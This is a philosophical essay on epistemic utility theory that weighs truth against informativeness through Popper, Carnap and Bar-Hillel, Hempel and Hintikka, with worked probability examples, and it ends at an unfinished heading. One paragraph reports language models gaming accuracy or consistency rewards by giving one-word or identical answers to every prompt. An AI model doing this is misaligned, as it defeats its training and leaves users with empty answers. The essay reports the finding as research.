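# The tradeoff between truth and informativeness in epistemic utility theory

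## Why an answer that cannot be wrong can be worthless

Epistemic utility theory is a branch of philosophy about what makes a belief or assertion good for the purposes of inquiry, regardless of whether it is profitable, comforting or polite. It takes its methods from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Truth cannot be the only thing we value in an answer, because the safest way to say something true is to say very little. In the twentieth century the philosophers Karl Popper, Carl Hempel and Isaac Levi each proposed a way of valuing how much a statement says as well as whether it is true, and their successors still disagree about how to weigh the two.

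Suppose someone half remembers when Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came out. Here are five answers they might give, each with an invented figure for how confident they could reasonably be in it.

| Answer | Confidence that it is true |
|---|---|
| On 24 November 1859 | 0.10 |
| In 1859 | 0.40 |
| In the 1850s | 0.80 |
| In the nineteenth century | 0.99 |
| Either in the nineteenth century or not | 1.00 |

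All five answers are true, and each follows logically from the one above it. The figures rise down the column, and no reasonable choice of figures could make them fall. "In the 1850s" is true whenever "in 1859" is true, and it is also true if the book came out in one of the other nine years of the decade. Its probability is therefore the probability of 1859 plus whatever probability those nine years have, here 0.40 + 0.40. In general, if statement A entails statement B, then

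P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A),

and the last term cannot be negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the matching rule for degrees of belief the name "No Drop": nobody should be more confident of a claim than of something the claim entails. The rule compares an answer only with weaker versions of itself. "In the 1870s" covers ten years and "in 1859" only one, yet the person in the example may well think the 1870s less likely.

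The answer at the bottom of the table is a tautology, a statement whose logical form makes it true in every possible case. It has probability 1 and cannot be wrong. Someone who had never heard of Darwin could give it, because it excludes no dates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes the general pattern as an inverse relationship between a proposition's content and its probability. This relationship mattered a great deal to Popper, who measured a statement's content by what it rules out.

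### Questions and their possible answers

Ruling something out is not enough to make an answer useful, because what it rules out may have nothing to do with what the questioner wanted to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the example of answering "Who was President of the United States in 1978?" with "Someone over three inches tall." This is true and excludes something, but most theorists would say it doesn't answer the question. The entry notes that one theorist, Braun, would accept it as a correct answer.

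A common way to define an answer precisely is to treat a question as a partition, a set of possibilities exactly one of which must be true. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984) worked out this view in detail in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*. A yes-or-no question has two such possibilities. "Which of Ann and Bill is coming to dinner?" has four: neither, only Ann, only Bill, or both.

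A complete answer leaves exactly one possibility open, while a partial answer rules out at least one but leaves several. Whether an answer is complete depends on the question, so "in the 1850s" is a complete answer to "in which decade?" but only a partial answer to "in which year?". A question with just one possibility has only the tautology as an answer, and Groenendijk and Stokhof remark that this is not a proper question at all.

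Some informative statements do not even partly answer the question. A person who learns the colour of the first edition's cover knows more about Darwin's book but still cannot rule out any year of publication. Other statements answer the question only for listeners who already know a related fact. "The year Big Ben first chimed" is enough for somebody who knows that year, but it doesn't yet rule out any year for anybody else, though it may give them something easier to look up.

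A partition also assumes that one of its possibilities is true. Suppose one person asks whether there was a quorum at a meeting, and another replies that the meeting never took place. The reply corrects this assumption instead of choosing one of the question's answers. "I don't know" is different because it describes the speaker and rules out none of the possibilities.

### Credence and expected utility

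The confidence figures for Darwin's book are credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1 that obey the rules of probability. The credences in a question's complete answers therefore add up to 1, and the credence in a partial answer is the sum of the credences in the complete answers it leaves open.

Credences alone do not determine which answer to give. That also depends on what the possible outcomes are worth, and the standard way to combine the two is expected utility. To find it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the method with an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is

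0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4,

and it is better to take the umbrella.

If the outcomes keep the same order of preference but their utilities change to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry with free hands, the better choice changes. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4, while leaving it at home has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so it is now better to leave it. Since the order is the same, the distances between the utilities must account for the change. Much of the dispute over truth and informativeness concerns distances of this kind. Philosophers broadly agree that a detailed truth is better than a less informative one and that either is better than an error, but that ordering does not determine how much risk of error the extra detail justifies.

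Epistemic utility theory applies decision theory to beliefs and answers. The outcomes are things like holding a true belief or giving a false answer, and their values reflect only the aims of inquiry.

### Believing truth and shunning error

The American philosopher William James gave the classic statement of those aims in 1896. He held that anyone who wants knowledge is under two separate commands, to believe truth and to shun error. A person who believes nothing avoids every error but gains no truths, while a person who believes everything gains every truth along with every falsehood. James was replying to W. K. Clifford, who had argued that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James compared this to a general telling soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

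*Jamesian epistemology formalised*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, turns the commands into numbers, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A true belief earns R (for "right") and a false belief costs W (for "wrong"). Suspending judgment earns nothing and costs nothing. For someone with credence p in a claim, the expected utility of believing it is

pR − (1 − p)W,

which is above zero when p is greater than W/(R + W).

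Suppose the credence is 0.65. With R = 1 and W = 2, belief has an expected utility of 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05, so suspending judgment is better. With R = 2 and W = 3, the expected utility is 1.30 − 1.05 = 0.25, so believing is better. Two people with the same evidence and the same credence can therefore reasonably differ over what to believe, because one gives error more weight relative to truth. But R cannot sensibly be larger than W, because believing both a claim and its denial, which guarantees one truth and one error, would then gain R − W and be better than suspending judgment on both.

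Read literally, neither of James's commands concerns how informative a truth is. A tautology is true, so anyone who accepts it obeys both. If the person who half remembers the date of Darwin's book has to give a single answer, with R = 1 and W = 2, the exact date has an expected utility of 0.10 − 1.80 = −1.70, and "in 1859" has −0.80. "In the 1850s" has 0.40, "in the nineteenth century" has 0.97, and the tautology has exactly 1. The tautology also has the highest expected utility for other values of R and W, because the expected utility of an answer with credence p is always lower by (1 − p)(R + W).

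This result depends on having to choose one answer. A believer can hold many beliefs at once, and if each is scored separately, the believer gets the score for "in the 1850s" as well as the score for the tautology, so the two don't compete. But when only one answer can be given, the tautology will always win unless true answers score higher for being more informative.

### Unspecific answers and vague answers

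In everyday speech, people call both "some time in the 1800s" and "it depends on many factors" vague, but the two answers have different faults. An unspecific answer has clear truth conditions but leaves many possibilities open. "Some time in the 1800s" is unspecific because it allows a hundred different years, which anyone can list. With a vague answer, it is unclear which possibilities are ruled out. "Around the middle of the century" allows 1850 and excludes 1801, but it is unclear whether it excludes 1862.

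Charles Sanders Peirce defined vagueness along these lines in 1902. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he attributed the uncertainty to the speaker's unsettled habits of language, not to the listener's ignorance. The entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two answers to the question of how many siblings Mary has, "two or four or six" and "many". A speaker who gives the first answer is unsure of the number, but the answer has precise truth conditions. With "many", one can count all of Mary's siblings and still not know whether the answer is true.

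A vague answer can still carry information. A listener who learns that someone is taller than 173 cm can rule out every height up to that figure. If the listener learns instead that the person is tall, they rule out no particular height but put more credence on the greater ones. Because a vague answer has no definite set of excluded possibilities, anyone who measures how much information an answer carries by counting what it excludes must first decide what the answer means.

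An unspecific answer can still be worth giving. Someone who knows only that the weather is on television channel "forty-something" does better to say so than to guess a number or keep quiet.

The same considerations apply to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because developers train them by rewarding some answers over others. An answer that contains little information is seldom false or inconsistent with the model's other answers, so a reward for accuracy or consistency alone can favour it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, report that training for factual accuracy alone could teach a model to give much shorter and less detailed answers. In one of their comparisons, however, an accuracy reward led the model to include more facts, some of them irrelevant. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More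 Factual?*, reproduced five methods for making models more factual and found that one cut answers to a single word on prompts that called for long answers.

When nobody knows the true answer, developers can still check whether a model's answers to related prompts are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) includes checks for forecasts. For example, a model should assign the same probability to a question and its paraphrase, and its probabilities for an event and its negation should add up to 1. Consistent answers can still be false or uninformative, and *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) shows that a model can earn the full reward for consistency by giving the same answer to every prompt.

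### The treaty example

An invented example lets us compare different theories on the same numbers. The question is in which city delegates signed a treaty. Someone with a patchy knowledge of the history has the following credences.

| City | Credence |
|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 |
| Vienna | 0.30 |
| Geneva | 0.15 |
| Berlin | 0.05 |

The credences add up to 1, so this person is certain that it was one of the four cities. There are fifteen possible answers. Four are complete answers, each naming one city. Ten are partial answers, of which six leave two cities open and four leave three. The last is the empty answer, "Paris, Vienna, Geneva or Berlin". The most probable answer that leaves two cities open is "Paris or Vienna", with a credence of 0.80, and the most probable one that leaves three open is "Paris, Vienna or Geneva", with 0.95.

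"In a French-speaking city" is the same answer as "Paris or Geneva" in different words, so it also has a credence of 0.65. "Somewhere in Europe" is a substantial claim that might be news to somebody else, but it is empty as an answer to this question because it leaves all four cities open. "Somewhere fairly central" is too vague for us to get a credence for it from the table, because it is unclear whether Paris qualifies.

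A person who answers "Paris" has a 0.50 chance of being wrong. Adding Vienna to the answer lowers that chance to 0.20, and adding Geneva as well lowers it to 0.05. Each addition also makes the answer less informative, and the four credences do not determine how much that loss should count.

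## How to measure how much a statement says

Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; German original 1934) represents all possible observation reports as a circle, and each theory rules out a sector of it. The wider the sector, the more the theory says about the world, and the more possible observations would refute it. An ideal theory would exclude everything except what actually happens.

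Popper (1962) explains in *Conjectures and Refutations* why we can't measure the content of a general law by the observations that follow from it. "All ravens are black" entails that there is no white raven here now, but it does not entail that there is a black one, because there may be no ravens here.

A statement can rule out more by covering more cases or by being more precise about each case. "All planets have circular orbits" says more than "all planets have elliptical orbits", because a circle is a special kind of ellipse. "All heavenly bodies have elliptical orbits" also says more than the same claim about planets alone. But the claim about circular planetary orbits and the claim about all heavenly bodies don't entail each other, so Popper's test can't rank them.

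When one statement does entail another, it has at least as much content and is no more probable, as with the dates for Darwin's book. Popper's example is a weather forecast. Suppose the probability of rain on Friday is 0.5, the probability of a fine Saturday is 0.6, and the two are independent. The forecast "rain on Friday and fine on Saturday" says more than either half, and its probability is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Popper concluded that scientists who want theories with more content cannot also aim for high probability. Newton's theory replaced Kepler's and Galileo's by making more predictions that could fail, so it was less probable in this logical sense.

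Popper complained in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that palmists and soothsayers make predictions so cautious and imprecise that they are very likely to come true. In his lecture *Science* (1957), he also said that astrologers kept their prophecies vague enough to explain away any apparent failure. The first trick is to be unspecific, as in "You will have some good news this year", which will probably be true. The second is to be vague, as in "A change is approaching", which lets the astrologer decide afterwards what would have counted as a change.

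### Three ways to put a number on content

Popper could not measure how much a theory says by counting the events it forbids. A theory that forbids an event also forbids that event combined with any other, so the list never ends. He scored tautologies 0 and contradictions 1, but he thought any scale covering all the statements in between must be partly arbitrary.

The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel avoided infinite lists by working with very simple artificial languages. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, imagine a census of three people, A, B and C, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person can fall into four categories, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. The content of a sentence is the set of results it excludes, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel give two measures of its size. If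 p(h) is the probability of a sentence h before any evidence comes in, then

cont(h) = 1 − p(h)

inf(h) = −log p(h).

With base-2 logarithms, inf is measured in bits, and a sentence with probability one half carries one bit. If we treat all 64 results as equally probable, the two measures give these figures.

| Sentence | Results left open | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial of one particular result | 63 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
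| A is female | 32 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| A is a young man and B is a young woman | 4 | 0.938 | 4.00 |
| A full description of all three people | 1 | 0.984 | 6.00 |

Both measures rank the sentences in the same order but space them very differently. Narrowing four open results to one adds less than 0.05 to cont and two bits to inf. The full description scores less than twice as high as "A is female" on cont and six times as high on inf. Since the tradeoff between truth and information depends on these distances, the choice of measure can change which answer is best.

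Carnap and Bar-Hillel show that inf and cont scores add up under different conditions. Inf scores add up when the sentences are independent, as "A is female" and "B is female" are. Each has an inf of one bit, and together they have two. Each also has a cont of 0.5, but together they have only 0.75, because both sentences exclude the 16 results in which A and B are male. Cont scores add up when the sentences exclude no result in common. "A is female" and "A is male or B is female" meet that condition, so their cont scores of 0.5 and 0.25 add up to the pair's 0.75. Their inf scores add up to only 1.42 bits, although the pair has an inf of two.

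Popper wavered between measures of this kind. In a later note to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he saw strong reasons for either 1 − p or a logarithmic scale. The philosopher Mattias Skipper has since used a logarithmic measure in a theory of guessing.

A simpler measure needs no probabilities. It is the share of a question's possibilities that an answer excludes:

number of possibilities excluded ÷ number of possibilities in the question.

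This counting measure equals cont in the census, because all 64 results are equally probable, but the two measures differ in the treaty example. The table below uses the person's credences for p.

| Answer | Credence | cont | inf (bits) | Share of cities excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris or Vienna | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Geneva or Berlin | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.32 | 0.50 |
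| Berlin | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.32 | 0.75 |

### Unlikely answers and redrawn possibilities

"Paris" and "Berlin" each settle the question completely by naming one city, but "Berlin" is far more informative on both cont and inf. "Geneva or Berlin" also scores higher than "Paris" on both measures, even though it leaves two cities open.

This measure is reasonable if we want to know how much an answer would surprise the person in the example. Somebody who is already half sure of Paris learns more from hearing "Berlin". But it is a poor measure of how fully an answer settles the question. It also varies from person to person, so a historian who strongly suspected Berlin would find "Paris" more informative.

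The counting measure gives the two cities the same score, but its scores depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we split Paris into the Left Bank and the Right Bank, the question has five possibilities, and "Paris" leaves two of them open. The score for "Paris" falls from 0.75 to 0.60 and the score for "Vienna" rises to 0.80, even though nobody has learned anything new about the treaty. The cont score for "Paris" is still 0.50.

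We can reply that the question was about cities, so the banks of the Seine don't matter. That reply helps less with quantities that vary continuously. Suppose a journey of 60 kilometres took between one and three hours, so its average speed was between 20 and 60 kilometres an hour. "It took less than two hours" excludes half of the possible times. "The average speed was more than 30 kilometres an hour" is true in the same cases, but it excludes only a quarter of the possible speeds. Popper made a related point about the claim that all adult men are more than two feet high. Any number for its content depends on how we measure height, and logic alone does not settle that.

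Using cont or inf does not automatically solve this problem. Treating equal intervals of time as equally likely gives different probabilities from treating equal intervals of speed as equally likely, so the probabilities they use have to come from something other than the list of possibilities.

### Irrelevant additions and contradictions

A speaker can also raise cont and inf by adding something that nobody asked about. Suppose the person in the treaty example says "Paris, and it was raining", and gives rain a probability of 0.1 whatever the city. The credence in the whole statement is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The statement has a cont of 0.95 and an inf of 4.32 bits, the same as "Berlin", even though the remark about rain doesn't narrow down the city.

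Popper knew that content was not enough. He compared the scientist with a judge, who asks for the whole truth but does not want a witness to wander off into irrelevant truths. He wrote in *Conjectures and Refutations* that we want interesting truth, and that what counts as interesting depends on the problem we are trying to solve. He also required a new theory to start from a simple and powerful unifying idea, such as a force that acts on both planets and apples. This requirement would exclude a theory made by joining unrelated claims, though Popper admitted it was "a bit vague".

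A more exact solution is to treat a question as a partition into possible answers, and count only the answers that a statement rules out. "Paris, and it was raining" then has the same score as "Paris", because both exclude Vienna, Geneva and Berlin. But what is relevant still depends on which question someone chooses. If the question had been "where did they sign, and in what weather?", the remark about rain would count.

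A problem with all three measures is that they give contradictions the highest possible score. "They signed in Paris and they did not sign in Paris" has a probability of 0, so its cont is 1 and its inf is infinite. It also excludes all four cities, which is the most the counting measure allows. Floridi's *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* calls this the Bar-Hillel-Carnap paradox. On Bar-Hillel and Carnap's theory, "a triangle has four sides" contains more information than "the earth has only one moon".

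Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted the result. They were measuring how much a sentence asserts, whether or not it is true. In a passage that Floridi quotes, they say that a contradiction asserts too much and is "too informative to be true". Other theorists have given contradictions a score of zero or excluded them. Floridi instead makes truth part of the definition of information and measures how far a statement departs from the actual situation.

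Excluding contradictions is the simpler choice for studying the tradeoff between truth and informativeness. None of the fifteen answers in the treaty example is a contradiction, because each leaves at least one city possible. Popper also required both consistency and content. Floridi's solution would make it harder to ask how much truth we should risk for information, because the measure of information would already depend on truth. We would also need to know the actual situation before we could say how informative an answer was.

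### Does wanting content mean wanting improbability?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that the aim of science is to find statements that have high content, and therefore low probability, but come close to the truth. He later tried to define this closeness, which he called "verisimilitude". Many readers found it paradoxical to prefer improbable theories, and Popper named the economist John Harsanyi as an example.

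One reply is that we can reasonably want two things that conflict. A buyer can want a large house at a low price, even though large houses usually cost more. Similarly, the conflict between content and probability means that we can't maximize both, but probability may still be worth something.

Critics can also reply that Popper's argument concerns a claim's prior probability, its probability before we take some piece of evidence into account. We usually want a high posterior probability, the probability once we have that evidence. A claim with a low prior probability can still have a high posterior probability.

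Suppose the person in the treaty example finds a delegate's letter, apparently written in Berlin on the day of the signing. Let the probability of finding such a letter be 0.9 if the delegates signed in Berlin and 0.01 if they signed anywhere else. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the credence in Berlin becomes

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.83.

The same calculation gives the other figures below.

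| Answer | Before the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Paris or Berlin | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Paris or Vienna | 0.80 | 0.15 |

"Berlin" had a cont of 0.95 before the letter turned up, and it is now probably true. It is also more probable than "Paris or Vienna", which had much less content and was sixteen times as probable before the letter.

Popper had considered posterior probabilities, and pointed out that evidence can never make a statement more probable than something it entails. "Berlin" entails "Paris or Berlin", and even after the letter, "Berlin" has a probability of 0.83 and "Paris or Berlin" 0.92. Anyone who valued only high probability would therefore still do best to say nothing. But Popper's point does not show that we should stop caring about probability, and it does not apply to pairs like "Berlin" and "Paris or Vienna", where neither answer entails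 the other.

He also held that universal laws have a probability of about zero in a large enough universe, however much evidence we collect. If so, distinguishing prior from posterior probability does little to help a law of physics. But this result depends on how we assign the priors. If a law's prior is even slightly above zero, the law can become probable by predicting things that its rivals make very unlikely. Evidence can never raise a prior of exactly zero.

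The letter also shows why the same probabilities cannot measure both how likely an answer is and how much it says. If we recalculate cont with the new credences, the score for "Berlin" drops from 0.95 to 0.17. Popper would accept this as a measure of how much "Berlin" adds to what the person now knows. But the answer still excludes the same three cities and is just as useful to a questioner who hasn't seen the letter. As long as cont uses current credences, an answer's probability and its content add up to 1, so no answer can score highly on both. Levi later avoided this by measuring information separately from credence.

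Popper's position is easier to defend as advice about which theories to test. He told his critics that he was looking for the hypothesis most worthy of further discussion, not necessarily one we should accept. A bold conjecture can be worth testing even if it is probably false, because we learn something when it fails. Maxwell (1972), in *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method*, objects that Popper never showed why his rules give us a better hope of achieving the aims of science than any others. Maxwell also argues that a new theory with less content than the old one can be worth accepting for a while if it solves an outstanding problem and has the potential to grow.

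A scientist choosing what to test is in a different position from someone who has to say where the delegates signed the treaty. Before the letter is found, "Berlin" may be well worth investigating, but as an answer it has a 0.95 chance of being wrong.

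## Hempel's epistemic utility and why its content term cancels

Hempel, in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), asked when scientists should accept a hypothesis that the evidence supports but does not prove. He represented scientific knowledge as a set K of all the statements scientists currently accept as presumably true. Any rule for adding to K had to ensure that K contained every logical consequence of its statements, because whatever follows from true statements is also true. The rule also had to keep K consistent, since a contradictory K would give no guidance about what to expect.

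Hempel proposed choosing what to accept by expected utility, using "epistemic utilities" that reflect only the aims of pure research. In *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction* (1981), he contrasts them with the practical utilities of a drug company. Tests give a probability of 0.75 that all the tablets in a batch are safe and effective. Accepting the batch is worth 200 if they are and −1,000 if they aren't, while rejecting it is worth −60 if they are and 300 if they aren't. Accepting therefore has an expected utility of 150 − 250 = −100 and rejecting has −45 + 75 = 30, so the company should reject the batch. A chemist who only wants to know whether the tablets are safe and effective has none of these gains and losses, so epistemic utilities need a different basis.

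We don't usually choose our beliefs, so applying a theory of choice here may seem odd. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (3)* (2014) gives a reply, defended by the philosopher Patrick Maher, that credences represent what a person believes and that accepting a hypothesis is a separate act. Scientists accept many theories they don't believe are literally true. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, by contrast, thought that scientists should report probabilities and not accept hypotheses at all.

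### Gains and losses in proportion to content

A hypothesis may repeat things that scientists already accept, and Hempel wanted to reward only what it adds. Let k be a single statement that sums up K. The content that a hypothesis h shares with k is "h or k", the strongest statement that follows from both. The rest of h's content is "h or not-k", which is equivalent to "if k, then h".

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's census shows how this works. Suppose we already know that A is female, and h is the claim that A and B are both female. It excludes 48 of the 64 possible results. Knowing that A is female already excluded 32 of those, so the new content of h is the other 16, in which A is female and B is male. If all the results have equal weight, h has a content of 0.75, of which only 0.25 is new.

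Hempel wrote m for the measure of content. It ranges from 0 to 1, is 0 only for logical truths, and is additive for statements that have no content in common. He treated rejecting h as accepting its denial, and assigned these utilities.

| Choice | If h is true | If h is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept h | m(h or not-k) | −m(h or not-k) |
| Reject h | −m(not-h or not-k) | m(not-h or not-k) |
| Suspend judgment | 0 | 0 |

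Let c be the probability of h given k. The expected utility of accepting h is

c × m(h or not-k) − (1 − c) × m(h or not-k) = m(h or not-k) × (2c − 1).

In the same way, the expected utility of rejecting h is m(not-h or not-k) × (1 − 2c). Since m is never negative, only c can determine which of these is above zero. We should therefore accept h if its probability is more than one half and reject it if its probability is less. At exactly one half, all three choices have an expected utility of 0. (A claim that already follows from k also scores 0, but it is in K anyway.)

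Content cancels because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. If one hypothesis has three times as much new content as another, accepting it brings three times the gain if it is true and three times the loss if it is false. Hempel noted that the same rule follows whichever measure of content we use. In terms of James's two commands, Hempel had set R equal to W for every hypothesis, so the threshold W/(R + W) is always one half.

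He called the result "far too liberal" for pure science, because scientists would have to accept a hypothesis with a probability of 0.51. We could make the rule stricter by penalizing errors more heavily. If accepting a false hypothesis lost nine times its content, the expected utility of accepting h would be m(h or not-k) × (10c − 9), and h would need a probability above 0.9, but content would still cancel.

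### A lottery with a thousand tickets

A higher threshold does not prevent the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961. Suppose K includes the statement that exactly one of a lottery's 1,000 tickets will win, and each has the same chance. The probability that ticket 1 loses is 0.999. If we measure content by the share of possible winners that a claim excludes, "ticket 1 loses" has a content of 0.001. Accepting it has an expected utility of

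0.001 × (2 × 0.999 − 1) = 0.000998,

which is tiny but above zero. We should therefore accept the claim, and the same calculation applies to every other ticket. Together the thousand claims entail that no ticket wins, which contradicts what K already says about the lottery.

Three tickets are enough to produce a contradiction under Hempel's rule, because each has a two-in-three chance of losing. With a threshold of 0.99, it would take more than a hundred tickets. For any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery produces the same problem.

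We can avoid the contradiction by accepting one claim at a time and then recalculating, but this leads us to accept a very improbable conclusion. Hempel required scientists to judge each new hypothesis against everything they already accept. Once we accept that ticket 1 loses, the probability that ticket 2 loses falls slightly, to 998/999. We can continue until only two tickets are left, each with a one-half probability of winning. We then accept that one of these two will win, though which two remain depends only on the order in which we considered the tickets. Before we began, that conclusion had a probability of 0.002. Had we considered it then, its expected utility would have been 0.998 × (0.004 − 1) = −0.994, and we would have rejected it.

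The paradox also depends on the requirement that K contain all the logical consequences of its members. We could drop that requirement and accept each claim about a ticket without accepting them all together. But then we could not accept an argument's conclusion just because we accept its premises and can see that it is valid.

In his 1981 paper, Hempel acknowledged that his measure led to the lottery paradox, but he still thought there was something "fundamentally right" about epistemic value. He blamed the failure on too narrow a view of the aims of science, because scientists also want their whole system of accepted hypotheses to be simple, to explain and to predict. He had already suggested in 1962 that a better measure might include simplicity and the power to systematize other statements.

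Whether these additions help depends on how they enter the calculation. If simplicity multiplies the gain and the loss equally, it cancels just as content did. If it is a bonus for accepting a hypothesis, the hypothesis can be acceptable with a probability below one half, making the rule even more liberal. The rule becomes stricter only if accepting a hypothesis carries a penalty, for example because it complicates the system. A penalty of 0.001 would keep "ticket 1 loses" out of K in the large lottery. In the three-ticket lottery, however, accepting that claim has an expected utility of 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.11, so the penalty would have to be more than a hundred times larger.

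### Choosing between rival answers

Content cancels when we ask only whether to accept a single claim. It matters when we choose between rival answers, because we then compare the sizes of their expected utilities as well as their signs. Hempel did not make this comparison. His three options were to accept a claim such as "Paris", reject it or suspend judgment. Levi later added options such as falling back on "Paris or Vienna". The calculations below, which are not Hempel's own, extend Hempel's measure to rival answers in the treaty example.

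| Answer | Credence (p) | Expected utility if content is the share of cities excluded | Expected utility if content is 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 0.05 | −0.675 | −0.855 |
| Paris | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris or Geneva | 0.65 | 0.150 | 0.105 |
| Paris, Geneva or Berlin | 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| Paris or Vienna | 0.80 | 0.300 | 0.120 |
| Paris, Vienna or Geneva | 0.95 | 0.225 | 0.045 |
| Any of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

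The empty answer is no longer the best. If we measure content by the share of cities excluded, "Paris or Vienna" is the best of the fifteen answers. If we measure it by 1 − p, "Paris or Vienna" ties with "Paris, Geneva or Berlin", even though the latter leaves one more city open and is less likely to be true.

There is a good reason to consider 1 − p. If we calculate m from the same probabilities as c, the new content of h is the probability that k is true and h is false. That equals P(k) × (1 − c), and P(k) is the same for every rival. The score for an answer with credence p is therefore proportional to

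(1 − p)(2p − 1) = −2p² + 3p − 1.

The slope of this curve is 3 − 4p, so the score peaks at p = 3/4, where it is 1/8. Credences of 0.70 and 0.80 are equally far from the peak, which explains the tie. If errors carry nine times the penalty, the peak moves to 0.95, halfway between the new threshold and certainty.

It is hard to see why 3/4 should be the best credence for an answer to every question. If the person becomes 0.99 confident of Paris, the score for "Paris" is only 0.0098, but adding "and it was raining", an independent claim with probability 0.75, raises it to about 0.125. We can prevent this by allowing only answers to the original question. The measure would still score "Paris" lower at 0.99 than at 0.75, because the new content of a claim shrinks as the claim becomes more certain.

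### Hintikka and Pietarinen's change to the cost of error

In 1966 the philosophers Jaakko Hintikka and Juhani Pietarinen proposed a different loss for false hypotheses. Someone who accepts h still gains cont(h) if it is true. If it is false, they lose cont(not-h), the information they would have had if they had accepted its denial. Huber (2008), in *Assessing theories, Bayes style*, works out the expected value. Let p(h) be the probability of h before some evidence e, and p(h given e) its probability afterwards. If we measure content by the earlier probabilities, cont(h) is 1 − p(h) and cont(not-h) is p(h). The expected utility of accepting h is then

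p(h given e) × (1 − p(h)) − (1 − p(h given e)) × p(h) = p(h given e) − p(h).

An answer's score is the amount by which the evidence has raised its probability, which equals p(h given e) + cont(h) − 1. An extra 0.1 of content therefore makes up for a 0.1 lower probability given the evidence. Content no longer cancels because a bold claim now has a large possible gain and a small possible loss. For "Berlin", with a credence of 0.05 before the evidence, the possible gain is 0.95 and the possible loss is 0.05.

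The letter apparently written in Berlin gives the following scores.

| Answer | Before the letter | After the letter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Geneva or Berlin | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Paris or Berlin | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Any of the four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Paris or Vienna | 0.80 | 0.15 | −0.65 |

"Berlin" is the best answer, even though the two answers that add another city are more probable. In general, an answer's score is the sum of the changes in probability for the cities it leaves open, so the best answer includes every city that has become more probable and no others.

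The rule needs probabilities from both before and after the evidence. Huber shows that if we also measure content with the later probabilities, every hypothesis has an expected utility of p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0, where p is its probability after the evidence. This is why Hintikka and Pietarinen measured content with the earlier probabilities. For someone who has only the original credences in the treaty example, all fifteen answers score 0, so the rule cannot rank them.

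A claim can also have a positive score while remaining improbable. Suppose a medical test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 0.01 to 0.10. "The patient has the disease" scores 0.09, while its denial scores −0.09 despite having a probability of 0.90. Accepting every claim with a positive score, as in Hempel's rule, also leads to a new version of the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, learning that ticket 1 has lost raises each remaining ticket's chance of winning from 1/1,000 to 1/999, so we would have to accept that each of them wins. We can avoid this by choosing only the highest-scoring answer, which is that the winner is one of the remaining 999 tickets.

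Huber argues for measures of this kind from how they behave as evidence accumulates. With enough evidence of the right sort, the probability of a true theory approaches 1 and that of a false theory approaches 0. The score of a true theory then approaches 1 − p(h), which is its original content, while a false theory ends up below zero. The most informative true theory therefore scores highest. This is a good reason for scientists to use the measure over a long inquiry, but it doesn't help someone who has to answer now with little evidence.

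Mapping Ignorance raises a problem about refuted theories for Levi's more general formula, p(h given e) − q × p(h), which is the same as Hintikka and Pietarinen's when q is 1. Once evidence has refuted a theory, adding any claim that does not follow from it improves its score, so Newtonian mechanics combined with stories about the Greek gods would score better than Newtonian mechanics alone. Similarly, if someone with the original credences learned that the delegates did not sign in Paris, "Paris" would score −0.50. If rain again has an independent probability of 0.75, "Paris, and it was raining" had a credence of 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375, so it would score −0.375, which is better. Huber thinks a measure should be able to rank refuted theories, since physicists have made progress even though almost every interesting theory in physics has turned out to be false. This measure does rank them, but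 it gives a refuted theory a better score when an irrelevant claim is added.

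## Levi's rule for how much to conclude

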